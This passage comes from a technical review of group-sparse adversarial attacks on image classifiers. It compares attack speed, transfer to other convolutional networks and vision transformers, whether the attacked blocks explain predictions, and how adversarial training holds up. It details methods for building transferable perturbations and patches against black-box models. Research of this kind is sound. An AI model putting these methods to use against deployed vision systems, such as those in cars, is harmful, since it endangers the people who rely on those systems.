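| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | 7.05 | 33.6 | 26.0 |

Targeted attacks took somewhat longer, but the methods ranked in the same order by speed. Sadiku and colleagues attribute part of GSE's speed to its simple steps, which don't require computing block norms, as StrAttack does, or singular vectors, as FWnucl does.

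GSE took 2.93 seconds per CIFAR-10 image when it attacked images one by one, 22 times as long as in batches of 100. The homotopy attack's 499 seconds should therefore be compared with the 2.93 seconds, which makes GSE about 170 times faster.

The speed ranking was different in Heshmati and colleagues' tests. For the hardest labels on CIFAR-10, GSE took about 33 times as long as FWnucl and six times as long as ATOS. On ImageNet, GSE was the fastest of the three, although ATOS took only 4% longer for the hardest labels on ResNet152. The faint version of ATOS took about twice as long as StrAttack for the hardest labels on the transformer. These reversals suggest that implementation, batch size and the number of restarts affect speed at least as much as the algorithm does.

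Grouping added little time on large classifiers. The group-wise version of ATOS took 11% longer than the pixel-wise version in the untargeted test on ResNet152, and 29% longer on the transformer. On the small CIFAR-10 network it took nine times as long, probably because the network's gradient is so quick to compute that summing over overlapping windows takes up most of the time.

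## Do concentrated perturbations carry over to other classifiers, including vision transformers?

An attacker who cannot see a classifier's parameters can make a perturbation on another model, the surrogate, and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also fools the target. The stickers that Wang and colleagues tried on commercial cars depended on transfer and mostly failed. Transfer can also help show whether the blocks changed by a group-sparse attack mark regions that any classifier needs or a quirk of one network, since the perturbation should work on many models only in the first case.

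### Why a perturbation can fail on a second model

The linear model used earlier shows how much depends on the choice of block. Let $g$ be the gradient on the surrogate and $h$ the gradient on the target, and suppose the wrong label's score must rise by $m$ on both. The shortest perturbation confined to a set of pixels $S$ that fools the surrogate raises the target's score by

$$m\,\frac{\langle g_S,h_S\rangle}{\lVert g_S\rVert^2}.$$

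Suppose an image has four blocks, with gradient norms of 5, 4, 1 and 1 on the surrogate and 1, 4, 5 and 1 on the target, and the two gradients point the same way inside each block. The shortest one-block perturbation that raises the surrogate's score by $m$ is in the first block, and it raises the target's score by only $0.2m$. A perturbation in the second block must be 25% longer, but it raises both scores by $m$. A dense perturbation raises the target's score by $0.63m$. Confinement can therefore help or harm transfer, depending on whether both models are sensitive to the chosen block.

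Most attacks also stop as soon as the surrogate's label flips, so the perturbation is barely large enough to fool the surrogate. In the example, the dense perturbation would fool the target if it were 1.6 times as long. Carlini and Wagner's loss has a setting that keeps the attack going until the wrong label leads by a chosen margin. Xu and colleagues note that attackers usually set this margin to zero when they care little about transfer.

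In a small transfer test of StrAttack, Xu and colleagues made 1,000 targeted examples on Inception v3 and ran them on six other convolutional networks. They counted a success whenever the target label was among the network's five most probable. StrAttack succeeded in 25% to 28% of cases on each network. Carlini and Wagner's dense attack succeeded in 23% to 25% on four of them and 15% on the two DenseNets. With 1,000 examples, chance could explain most of the 2- or 3-point gaps on the first four networks, but not the 10- and 11-point gaps on the DenseNets. An older dense attack, IFGSM, did better than StrAttack on ResNet50, by 27% to 25%. The scoring is also lenient, since an image whose target label ranks fifth may still be classified correctly.

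### Steering a generator towards important blocks

In *Transferable Structural Sparse Adversarial Attack Via Exact Group Sparsity Training*, Ming, Ren and colleagues (2024) tried to choose blocks that would matter to several models. They hypothesize that different networks rely on overlapping regions of an image, so a perturbation in those regions should transfer better than one fitted to the pixels where the surrogate is most vulnerable.

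The starting point is TSAA, the attack in *Transferable Sparse Adversarial Attack*. It trains a generator, a neural network that takes any image and outputs the perturbation's magnitudes $r$ and mask $m$. Because the generator has to learn changes that work across all of ImageNet, it is less able to exploit the quirks of a single image. Once trained, it takes about 0.01 seconds per image, while GreedyFool, which optimises each perturbation separately, took 74 seconds on Inception v3.

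Ming and colleagues add a map of important blocks, computed from the surrogate. They take the feature maps $A^{(d)}$ of an intermediate layer, weight each by the sum of its gradients, add them up and enlarge the result to the size of the image. This is a class activation map, a common way to show which regions support a label:

$$F=\mathrm{enlarge}\Big(\sum_d w_d\,A^{(d)}\Big),\qquad w_d=\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial Z_y}{\partial A^{(d)}_{ij}}.$$

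Each block's importance is the Euclidean norm of $F$ inside it. The block mask $c$ is 1 inside the 60% of blocks with the highest importance and 0 elsewhere. Blocks are 13×13 pixels for Inception v3 and 8×8 for ResNet50.

The generator first outputs a continuous score $\rho$ for each position, and the attack switches a pixel on if $c\,\rho$ exceeds 0.5. This step blocks the gradient, so during training a random share of the scores skips it and stays continuous. The training loss is

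$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(x+r\odot m)+\lambda_1\lVert m\rVert_1+\lambda_2\lVert\rho-c\odot m\rVert^2 .$$

The last term pulls the scores towards their rounded values inside the important blocks and towards zero outside them. A "hard" variant, which compares them only inside the important blocks, transferred slightly less well.

Training takes two stages because a strong sparsity penalty made the perturbation vanish after a few iterations, while a weak one left too many changed pixels. In the first stage, the penalty's weight $\lambda_1$ is zero and the block mask guides the generator only mildly. The second stage turns on the penalty and makes the guidance much stronger.

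The table gives attack success rates on 5,000 ImageNet images, with no pixel value changed by more than 10 out of 255. Both generators changed about 14% of pixels with Inception v3 as the surrogate and 10.5% with ResNet50.

| Surrogate | Attacked model | TSAA (no block guidance) | With block guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Inception v3 itself | 87.7% | 91.7% |
| Inception v3 | ResNet50 | 45.3% | 47.4% |
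| Inception v3 | VGG16 | 50.4% | 57.2% |
| Inception v3 | DenseNet161 | 29.0% | 39.3% |
| Inception v3 | Average of the three others | 41.6% | 47.9% |
| ResNet50 | ResNet50 itself | 72.9% | 91.3% |
| ResNet50 | Inception v3 | 9.2% | 14.8% |
| ResNet50 | VGG16 | 39.5% | 57.7% |
| ResNet50 | DenseNet161 | 51.2% | 44.9% |
| ResNet50 | Average of the three others | 33.3% | 39.1% |

Training a generator improved transfer to other networks far more than guiding it did. Three attacks that optimise each image separately fooled Inception v3 almost every time, but at similar numbers of changed pixels their success rate on the other three networks averaged only about 10%. The unguided generator raised this average to 41.6%, and block guidance added another six percentage points.

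### Does the gain come from shared regions?

Block guidance also made the attack stronger on the surrogate. With ResNet50 as the surrogate, the success rate on it rose by 18 points, three times the average gain on the other networks. The ratio of success on the other networks to success on ResNet50 fell from 46% to 43% with guidance. The guided generator may therefore simply be a better attack on ResNet50, with part of its strength carrying over to the other networks. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, the same ratio rose from 47% to 52%, which fits the hypothesis better.

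Ming and colleagues changed the mask, the rounding of positions and the training schedule together, so the comparison with TSAA doesn't show which change produced the gain. Training the same generator with randomly chosen blocks, or with the least important ones, would test the choice of region directly. They report that guidance made the perturbations from the two surrogates more similar in how they are distributed between important and unimportant blocks. But the training pushes both generators towards important blocks, which in itself produces some of this similarity. The map also comes from the surrogate alone, so it doesn't show whether the same blocks are important to the target.

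The guidance is also loose. On Inception v3, 60% of the grid is 317 blocks, and the perturbation could spread across all of them by changing about 40 of the 169 pixels in each. The result therefore concerns where a fairly sparse perturbation lies and provides little evidence about perturbations confined to a few blocks.

Ming and colleagues suggest that the result on DenseNet161 was worse because guidance shifted ResNet50's perturbations towards a pattern that suits VGG16. Their tests with changes of any strength are evidence against this explanation. With 0.6% of pixels changed in those tests, guidance lowered success on VGG16 from 86.0% to 82.8% and raised it on DenseNet161 from 60.2% to 61.8%.

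Those tests also show that transfer depends heavily on the target network. Perturbations from the unguided Inception v3 generator fooled Inception v3 on 61% of images and VGG16 on 86%. The generator never used VGG16, so its perturbations can hardly be fitted better to VGG16 than to Inception v3. VGG16 must therefore be easy to fool with strong changes to a few pixels. Testing random colours at the same positions would show how much of the transfer is due to this fragility.

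Guidance helped most when the attacker wanted a particular label. For the target "bubble", when changes could be of any strength, guidance raised the average success rate on the other networks from 7.7% to 37.7% with Inception v3 as the surrogate and from 6.5% to 17.3% with ResNet50. Ming and colleagues report these results for only one label, and some labels are much easier to reach than others.

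### How a vision transformer divides an image

A convolutional network combines neighbouring pixels layer by layer, so a local change spreads gradually. A vision transformer instead splits the image into a fixed grid, usually 196 squares of 16×16 pixels, and turns each square into a list of numbers called a token. An extra "class token" gathers the information for the final label.

In every layer, each token becomes a weighted average of all the tokens in the layer before. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, write this in simplified form as

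$$x_i^{l}=\sum_j\alpha_{ij}\,x_j^{l-1},\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{e^{Z_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{Z_{ik}}},$$

where $Z_{ij}$ measures how well token $j$ matches what token $i$ is looking for. If all 197 scores are equal, each token has a weight of 0.5%. If an attacker raises one token's score by 5, its weight becomes 43%. One altered square can thus affect the whole image within a single layer.

An attacker who uses the same grid can perturb one block and cover exactly one token. A 16×16 block offset from the grid by one pixel in each direction overlaps four tokens and covers none of them fully. Gu and colleagues found that one aligned block fooled DeiT-small (DeiT-S) on 61.5% of images, compared with 47.9% for a block placed at random.

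Moving a finished perturbation weakens the attack more. Blocks made for DeiT-small worked on about 0.3% of images after a one-pixel shift and about 8% after a 16-pixel shift, which puts them exactly on a neighbouring token. On the smaller DeiT-tiny, the figures were about 2.5% and 29%. ResNet50 was just as sensitive to shifts when patches were fitted to one image. A one-pixel shift left 0.06% of these patches working, and a 16-pixel shift left at most 0.31%. *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (2023) nevertheless presents the need for exact alignment as a difference between vision transformers and convolutional networks.

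### Are transformers weaker than convolutional networks?

Three groups compared the two families by letting an attacker replace all the pixels in one 16×16 square. The table gives the share of correctly classified ImageNet images that were misclassified after the attack. For Fu's and Joshi's groups, the shares are approximate, calculated from accuracy before and after the attack.

| Comparison | DeiT (transformer) | ResNet-50 (convolutional) |
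|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | 61.5% | 30.6% |
| Fu and colleagues | 92% | 68% |
| Joshi and colleagues | 80% | 77% |

Gu and colleagues have the best-controlled design. They trained ResNet-50 and DeiT-small with the same recipe because they had found that training choices alone can greatly change how easily a patch fools a network. ResNet-50 remained harder to fool when more squares were perturbed. Two squares fooled it on 59.3% of images, compared with 95.4% for DeiT-small.

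Fu and colleagues attacked published models with Patch-Fool, which was designed for transformers. It selects the square whose token receives the most attention in the fifth layer, then adds a term to the loss that draws still more attention to it. Neither step makes much difference. Rewriting a random square left DeiT-S with 7.4% accuracy, compared with 6.3% for the selected one, and the attention term lowered the larger DeiT-B's accuracy under attack only from 22.1% to 19.0%. Gu and colleagues likewise found that DeiT-tiny was about equally vulnerable at every position. ResNet18 was most vulnerable near the centre, even when the object was in a corner, so a convolutional network's weak regions are partly due to its architecture.

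Joshi, Jagatap and Hegde (2021) reached the same conclusion on weaker evidence in *Adversarial Token Attacks on Vision Transformers*. Their attack changes the squares with the largest gradient norms, and they ran it on 300 images. With so few images, the gap between DeiT and ResNet-50 could be due to chance. The gap between ResNet-101, which kept 49.5% accuracy, and ResNet-50, which kept 19.9%, was larger.

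Attention, more than the division into squares, seems to make vision transformers vulnerable. Gu and colleagues tested MLP-Mixer, which divides the image in the same way but has no attention. Changing one square fooled it on 31.4% of images, about as often as ResNet50. Swin, a transformer in which squares attend only to others in the same local region, was also about as hard to fool as the convolutional networks.

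### Concentrated or scattered changes

The ranking can reverse when the attacker spreads the same number of pixels over more squares. Fu and colleagues allowed about 250 changed pixels, nearly enough to fill one square, and varied how many squares could contain them. The table gives the remaining accuracy.

| Squares allowed | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | All 196 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 7.9% | 3.6% | 1.4% | 2.6% | 3.6% |
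| ResNet-50 | 24.0% | 6.9% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The transformer, DeiT-S, is weaker than the convolutional ResNet-50 when all the changed pixels lie in one square, but ResNet-50 is weaker when they can spread over 16 or more. Some of this reversal arises because the search did not find the best attack. DeiT-S's accuracy rose from 1.4% with 16 squares to 3.6% with all 196, even though an attacker allowed all 196 could still use the best 16. With only 25 changed pixels, however, ResNet-50 was clearly weaker even when they all lay in one square, with 57.0% accuracy compared with 69.0% for DeiT-S.

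Joshi and colleagues agree that transformers hold up about as well as ResNets when the changed blocks are smaller than a token. But when they scattered 256 changed pixels over the image, DeiT kept 4.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 14.0%, the reverse of Fu and colleagues' ranking. Joshi and colleagues choose the pixels once, from their gradients, while Fu and colleagues keep revising the choice. Fu and colleagues' attack left ResNet-50 with only 0.2% accuracy, so the 14.0% probably reflects a weak search.

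The disagreement is sharper for faint changes. Fu and colleagues limited changes in one square to 8 steps out of 255, which fooled DeiT-Ti on about 20% of images and ResNet-18 on about 37%. The transformer became easier to fool than the ResNet only when the limit was much higher. Under the same 8-step limit, Gu and colleagues fooled DeiT-tiny on 11.2% of images and ResNet18 on 2.9%. The two groups trained their models differently. Fu and colleagues also picked the most promising square for each network, and this helps an attack on a ResNet more than one on a transformer. Joshi and colleagues agree with Gu and colleagues when five squares may change, but they give the limit as 1 step in one place and 8 in another.

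Perturbations can also line up with the token grid even when the attack isn't designed for it. Heshmati and colleagues used several versions of ATOS to alter a photograph of a chickadee until ViT-s16 labelled it "vacuum". Even the versions that measure sparsity by single pixels or channel values produced changes that follow the model's token squares. This is probably because further changes inside a token have more effect once it has begun to attract attention. This is only one image, and the alignment wasn't measured, but it suggests that the surrogate's architecture influences the pattern of the perturbation.

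### Transfer between the two families

Such a mark could hinder transfer, and perturbations made on convolutional networks do carry over poorly to transformers. Ming and colleagues tested their guided generators on four transformers, allowing changes of any size to about half a per cent of the pixels.

| Surrogate | ViT-S/32 | DeiT-T/16 | PiT-T | LeViT-128 | Average | Average for TSAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
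| Inception v3 | 32.2% | 13.2% | 16.8% | 11.5% | 18.4% | 16.4% |
| ResNet50 | 28.7% | 9.6% | 9.2% | 8.8% | 14.1% | 11.4% |

The same perturbations averaged 67% and 62% on other convolutional networks. Block guidance added two or three points on the transformers, mostly on ViT-S/32, so targeting regions important to a convolutional surrogate helps little there.

Ming and colleagues suggest that cutting the image into squares breaks up the structure of the perturbation. ViT-S/32 fits this explanation, since it has the largest squares and was the easiest to fool. LeViT doesn't, because it was the hardest to fool on average even though it processes the image with convolutional layers first. Perturbations from Inception v3 transferred better than those from ResNet50, even though they had to be shrunk from 299×299 to 224×224 pixels, which could also have hindered transfer. Those from ResNet50 were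 already the right size.

Perturbations made on transformers also transfer poorly. Gu and colleagues report that their patches hardly work on other models or other images, even when aligned with the grid. *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers* (2021) found very low transfer for conventional attacks in general, even from large transformers. It attributes this to the usual practice of attacking only the final class token, which ignores information in earlier layers. Treating one transformer as a collection of classifiers, one for each layer, and attacking them together raised transfer significantly. A group-sparse attack could use the same loss, but ATOS, published in 2025, attacks only the final output, and Heshmati and colleagues tested each perturbation only on the model they made it for.

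## Do the attacked blocks show what the classifier relies on?

If an attacker can change an image's label by altering only a few blocks, the classifier may have relied on those blocks to choose the label. Several papers draw this inference. Xu and colleagues write that StrAttack identifies "minimally sufficient regions" for a successful attack. Sadiku and colleagues call their attack GSE, short for "Group-wise Sparse and Explainable". Heshmati and colleagues argue that ATOS highlights regions that are critical to the network.

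Most of the evidence comes from computing a map of the pixels that matter to the classifier and measuring how much of the perturbation falls on them.

### Two maps and an overlap score

The adversarial saliency map rates each channel value by its usefulness to an attacker. Let $l$ be the true label and $t$ the target. In Xu and colleagues' version, value $i$ gets the rating

$$\frac{\partial Z_t}{\partial x_i}\left|\frac{\partial Z_l}{\partial x_i}\right|\quad\text{if}\quad \frac{\partial Z_t}{\partial x_i}\ge 0\ \text{ and }\ \frac{\partial Z_l}{\partial x_i}\le 0,$$

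and zero otherwise. An invented image with four channel values shows how this works.

| Channel value | Gradient of $Z_t$ | Gradient of $Z_l$ | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −2 | 6 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | 1 | 0 |

Raising value 1 strengthens the target label and weakens the true one, so its rating is high. Raising value 3 strengthens both, so its rating is zero. Value 4 also gets zero, although lowering it would help the attacker more than raising value 2 by the same amount. The map therefore misses places where darkening a channel would help the attacker.

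Sadiku and colleagues print the definition with "or" in place of "and", which would give value 3 a rating of 2. This is probably a misprint, because their version could produce negative ratings and they describe the map as non-negative.

The interpretability score uses a mask $B$ that marks every rating above some threshold, usually a percentile:

$$\mathrm{IS}(\delta)=\frac{\lVert B\odot\delta\rVert}{\lVert\delta\rVert}.$$

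Suppose the mask marks only value 1, and the attacker changes value 1 by 0.3 and value 2 by 0.4. The perturbation has length 0.5, so the score is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. If a lower threshold adds value 2 to the mask, the same perturbation scores 1. An equal change to all four values scores 0.5 when the mask marks one of them, because the score is a ratio of lengths and $\sqrt{1/4}=0.5$.

The score can also use a class activation map, like the one that guided Ming and colleagues' generator. Here the map comes from the last convolutional layer, and the weights are the network's own instead of sums of gradients. If $f_k[i,j]$ is the activation of feature $k$ at position $(i,j)$ and $w_k^l$ is that feature's weight for label $l$, the map is

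$$\mathrm{CAM}_l[i,j]=\sum_k w_k^l\,f_k[i,j].$$

In a network that averages each feature over all positions before the final layer, the map's entries add up to the label's logit, apart from a scale factor and a constant. The map therefore shows how much each position contributes to the logit, but its resolution is coarse. Inception v3 has an 8×8 grid of positions for a 299×299-pixel image, so one position covers about eight of StrAttack's 13×13-pixel blocks.

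### The published scores

Xu and colleagues computed the score for 500 ImageNet images, using class activation maps to mark the regions. StrAttack averaged 0.77 and Carlini and Wagner's dense attack averaged 0.65. Squaring these scores gives roughly the share of the perturbation's squared length that falls on the marked regions, about 59% and 42%. These shares need to be compared with how much of the image the maps mark, because a perturbation of equal strength everywhere would also score 0.65 if the maps marked 42% of the image.

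With the adversarial saliency map, StrAttack also scored higher than the dense attack at thresholds from the 30th to the 90th percentile. Xu and colleagues concede that this improvement does not look significant, but stress that StrAttack changes far fewer pixels.

Sadiku and colleagues ran targeted attacks on 1,000 images per dataset and plotted the scores for thresholds from the 50th to the 90th percentile. GSE scored higher than the other group-sparse attacks, especially at high thresholds. The group-sparse attacks scored higher than two pixel-sparse attacks, Sparse-RS and PGD0 (a gradient attack that limits how many pixels change). In Heshmati and colleagues' tests with the hardest target labels, the faint version of ATOS scored higher than StrAttack on every model. The homotopy attack scored about the same as ATOS on CIFAR-10, but it fooled the classifier on only about half of the images.

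### How much of the agreement is built in?

The saliency map and the attacks use closely related gradients. StrAttack's loss compares the target class's logit with the largest other logit, which at the start is normally the true label's. The map multiplies the gradients of the same two logits. Some overlap would therefore occur even if neither reflected what the classifier relied on for its original prediction.

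The four-value example shows the size of the effect. In a linear model, the shortest perturbation that raises $Z_t-Z_l$ is proportional to the difference between the gradients, $(5, 2, 1, -3)$. If only value 1 is marked, this perturbation scores 0.80, while an equal change to every value scores 0.5. Keeping only the perturbation's two strongest entries raises its score to 0.86, and keeping only the strongest raises it to 1. Making a perturbation sparser can therefore improve its score without using any more information about the classifier.

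This matters for the comparison between StrAttack and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which use the same kind of loss but differ in sparsity. A fairer baseline for StrAttack would be the dense Carlini–Wagner perturbation, restricted to its strongest blocks and optimised again.

Shared gradients can't explain all the results, however. PGD0 uses gradients and changes few pixels, but it still scored lower than the group-sparse attacks. Class activation maps also don't use gradients with respect to the image, so their agreement with StrAttack is less automatic. But photographs often show the object near the centre, and any perturbation concentrated there would tend to overlap with the object's activation map. Scores for random central blocks would show how much this matters. (An attack steered by an activation map, like Ming and colleagues' generator, overlaps with the map by design.)

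### Changing an answer and supporting it

Altering a region can change the classifier's answer even if the classifier did not rely on that region for its original answer. LaVAN's visible patches lay near a corner, away from the main object, and still fooled Inception v3 in most attempts. The classifier presumably had not relied on that corner to recognise the object.

The same problem arises with faint changes. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, StrAttack turns an "ostrich" into a "unicycle" by changing blocks that resemble a unicycle's frame. This may show what the network associates with unicycles, but it is weak evidence about which part of the photograph led to the answer "ostrich". In pictures containing both the original and the target object, they found that the perturbation suppresses the original object's region and strengthens the target's. The list of changed blocks alone does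 not show which blocks were suppressed and which were strengthened.

One defence is that the blocks show only why the classifier chose one label over another. Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020) take this view in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*. For a handwritten 7, their method highlights the upper left when the alternative is a 9 and the lower right when it is a 2. Both areas are empty, but a stroke there would make the 7 look like the other digit, so its absence is evidence for a 7. On this view, the important region changes with the target, so no single set of blocks explains the label.

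Hsieh and colleagues also require more of an explanation than a successful attack. For a set of features $S$, they define

$$\varepsilon_S=\min_\delta\ \lVert\delta\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+\delta)\neq y,\quad \delta=0\ \text{outside } S,$$

where $f$ gives the classifier's label and $y$ is the original one. If $S$ contains the relevant features, $\varepsilon_S$ should be small. Freezing $S$ and attacking everything else should also be hard, so $\varepsilon$ should be large for the remaining features. A group-sparse attack looks for blocks where changes work, but doesn't test whether changes elsewhere would work equally well.

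An attack could often have succeeded with fewer pixels or different blocks. In the untargeted test on ResNet50, GSE and StrAttack both always succeeded, but StrAttack changed over four times as many pixels on average as GSE, so its regions were usually far from minimal. On the transformer DeiT-S, Fu and colleagues found that rewriting a random square was almost as effective as rewriting a selected one. If nearly any square can change the prediction, the attacker's choice is weak evidence of what the classifier used.

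*Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* (2022) proves that its importance score is positive for every feature that the closest adversarial perturbation changes and zero for the others. But the proof assumes there is only one closest perturbation. An experimenter could check for alternatives by freezing the blocks changed in a first attack and running the attack again on the rest of the image.

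### Can the maps be trusted?

Even a high overlap is useful only if the map reflects the classifier. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested several kinds of map by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and by training networks on shuffled labels. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change in both tests.

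Guided Backpropagation, a popular method that discards negative gradients at each layer, produced almost the same map after the weights were randomized. Some other maps still showed the object's outline, though their positive and negative values were scrambled. An edge detector, which uses no classifier, produced similar pictures. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) recounts that only two of the methods fully passed.

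These failures are less damaging for group-sparse attacks than they may seem, because the two methods that passed, plain gradients and GradCAM, are close relatives of the adversarial saliency map and the class activation map. However, Adebayo and colleagues did not test those two maps. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) also describes the check as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet, so passing it does not show that a map is accurate.

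Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) show in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* that a gradient map can highlight parts of an image that the classifier barely relies on. They built images by stacking two blocks in random order, one containing a handwritten 0 or 1 and the other a meaningless pattern. Their networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the pattern left almost every prediction unchanged. But the gradients of ordinarily trained networks highlighted both blocks.

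Shah and colleagues attribute this to other training images, in which the digit is in the opposite position. When they always put the digit on top, the gradients highlighted only the top block. An attack that follows gradients could therefore pick the meaningless block and draw part of the other digit there. The blocks it picked would show where the network can find a digit in general, but not what the network used in this image.

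They found a similar problem on photographs. They trained some new networks on images that kept only the pixels with the largest gradients, and others on images that kept only the pixels with the smallest. On CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, when the images kept less than 40% of their pixels, the networks trained on small-gradient pixels were more accurate. This test concerns single pixels, and a retrained network may use information that the original ignored. Still, the result undermines the assumption that sensitive pixels are the informative ones. The assumption was much better supported for networks trained to resist attacks. Their gradients also highlighted only the digit in the two-block images.

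### Images from robust models

An attack on such a robust model may therefore be a better guide to what the model uses. Heshmati and colleagues present their ATOS images from robust models as counterfactual explanations, which are meaningful images close to the original that receive a different label. Comparing the two lets a person see what would have had to be different for the label to change.

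They relaxed the limits on how visible the changes could be and attacked two robust ImageNet models, a convolutional network and a Swin transformer. The changed regions resemble the new class. But on ordinary models, they found that the changes lie only partly on the object and mean little to a human viewer.

The evidence consists of eight ATOS images, made by attacking two randomly chosen photographs on two models, with both an untargeted attack and one aimed at the hardest label. StrAttack also succeeded in all eight cases, but Heshmati and colleagues judged some of its changes less meaningful. They report no ratings by independent viewers.

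The images also don't show how much the grouping contributes. Heshmati and colleagues note that successful perturbations of robust models tend to be visible and meaningful anyway. All four attacks in the comparison are group-sparse, so a dense or pixel-sparse attack on the same photographs would be a useful control.

Heshmati and colleagues also find it notable that the untargeted attack ends at a label close in meaning to the original. Both models labeled one attacked photograph "snail", for example. But the attack always pushes the image toward the most probable wrong label, which for a good classifier is often a similar class.

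### Covering the chosen blocks

An experimenter could test this directly by covering the attacked blocks in the unaltered image and measuring how far the original label's score falls. The same measurement would then be repeated with random blocks that have the same total area, arrangement and distance from the centre. If the attacked blocks matter more to the original answer, covering them should lower the score more. Covering the blocks with the largest gradients would also show whether the attack adds anything to a single gradient calculation.

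*Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017) describes two versions of this idea. The "deletion game" is to find the smallest region whose removal sharply lowers the score, and the "preservation game" is to find the smallest region that is enough to maintain it. Xu, Sadiku, Heshmati and their colleagues report overlap scores and example images instead of such a test.

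Hsieh and colleagues come closest to testing this. Their method, Greedy-AS, builds a set of features using the attack criteria above. They replaced features with random values, most important first, and measured the area under the curve of the original label's score. For insertion, they started with random values and restored the most important features first. The table gives averages over 100 ImageNet images. SHAP estimates each feature's contribution from many partly masked images.

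| Ranking of features | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy-AS | 219.5 | 183.7 |
| Plain gradient | 276.8 | 86.2 |
| SHAP | 143.3 | 28.1 |
| Random | 314.8 | 31.7 |

Features chosen for their vulnerability to attack mattered more than random ones in both tests, which supports the link between attacks and explanations. But Greedy-AS is not a group-sparse attack, and the random ranking does not match the features Greedy-AS chose in arrangement or distance from the centre.

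The SHAP row shows why one test is not enough. SHAP did best on deletion but slightly worse than random on insertion. Hsieh and colleagues suspect that it does well on deletion by picking pixels that are easy to exploit but have no meaning, and the same suspicion applies equally to blocks chosen by an attack. *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (2019), which uses adversarial perturbations as explanations, reports the best score on deletion but only joint third place on insertion. *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (2022) gives examples in which the two tests rank the same pair of maps in opposite orders.

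Insertion can also test the new label. *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients* (2019) gives examples where a network recognises a normal image from the highlighted parts alone. For adversarial images, the false label appeared only when almost the whole image was present. If the same holds for group-sparse attacks, the changed blocks produce the new label only together with the rest of the picture.

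Covering blocks may also produce an image unlike anything in the training data. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) raises this objection against tests that alter images, including Hsieh and colleagues'. The result also depends on what fills the covered blocks. Black filling barely changes a dark dog, for instance, so the dog would seem unimportant even if the classifier relies on it.

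Shah and colleagues' two-block images largely avoid these problems, because the experimenter knows which half contains the digit. One could test the explanatory claim without a saliency map by running StrAttack, GSE or ATOS on these images and counting how many changed blocks fall in the half without the digit.

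## Which defences hold against perturbations confined to blocks?

The usual way to make a classifier robust is adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples made during training. For each batch of images, an attack looks for the permitted perturbations that raise the loss most, and the training step then adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to lower that loss:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal S}\ \mathcal L_\theta(x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i).$$

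The set $\mathcal S$ contains the perturbations that the model learns to withstand. Most public robust models use a dense budget.

### Why dense training can leave blocks exposed

One common budget for CIFAR-10 lets every channel value change by up to 8 steps out of 255, and another limits the Euclidean length to 0.5. Turning a single black pixel white changes its three channel values by 255 steps each, for a Euclidean length of 1.73. A strong change to one pixel therefore lies outside both budgets, so training within those budgets never prepares the model for it.

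Training against dense perturbations can favour a model that is more vulnerable to block attacks. Suppose two linear models both give the true label a lead of 10. In model A, the lead has a gradient of 0.1 with respect to each of the 3,072 channel values. In model B, the gradient is 1 for the 60 values in one 4×5 block and zero for all others. Changing every value by 8/255 can lower the lead by 9.6 in model A and 1.9 in model B, so both still classify the image correctly and B appears more robust. Changing only the values in the block, by 0.5 each, can lower the lead by 3 in model A and 30 in model B, so B misclassifies the image.

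Real models show a similar weakness. Zhong and Liu used their combined attack, with 20 scattered pixels, on ten public CIFAR-10 models trained against attacks with non-sparse budgets. Models trained against attacks with a limit on the largest change kept 5.3% to 6.7% accuracy, and those trained against attacks with a limit on Euclidean length kept 4.9% to 14.1%. Two models trained against attacks with a limit on the $\ell_1$ sum kept about 17%, perhaps because such attacks already produce fairly sparse perturbations.

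### Group-sparse attacks on dense-trained models

Sadiku and colleagues attacked a ResNet50 trained against perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 3. The table compares 10,000 untargeted attacks on this robust model with their earlier results on an ordinary ResNet50.

| Attack | Success on robust model | Changed pixels, ordinary / robust | Windows touched, ordinary / robust | Euclidean length, ordinary / robust |
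|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSE | 98.5% | 1,629 / 14,246 | 3,428 / 20,990 | 1.50 / 13.9 |
| StrAttack | 100% | 7,265 / 16,163 | 11,693 / 22,097 | 2.31 / 13.2 |
| FWnucl | 35.1% | 13,760 / 26,542 | 16,345 / 25,956 | 1.81 / 15.6 |

Sadiku and colleagues conclude that robust models struggle to defend against GSE. The success rate alone supports this, but GSE had to change almost nine times as many pixels as it did without adversarial training, about 16% of a 299×299 image. Its perturbations were also more than four times as large in norm as any used to train the model. Because GSE has no fixed limit on perturbation size, these increases are more informative than the success rate. Adversarial training made the attack much harder to confine, and GSE lost most of its lead over StrAttack.

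The lengths in the table should be read with caution. Sadiku and colleagues give FWnucl's radius as 5, and a perturbation's Euclidean length cannot exceed its group nuclear norm, so a length of 15.6 is impossible at that radius. Either they raised the radius for this test or they measured the lengths on a different scale, which would also affect the figure for GSE. The pixel counts do not depend on the scale, but they may be slightly low because Sadiku and colleagues drew the images at random, probably including some that the model already mislabels.

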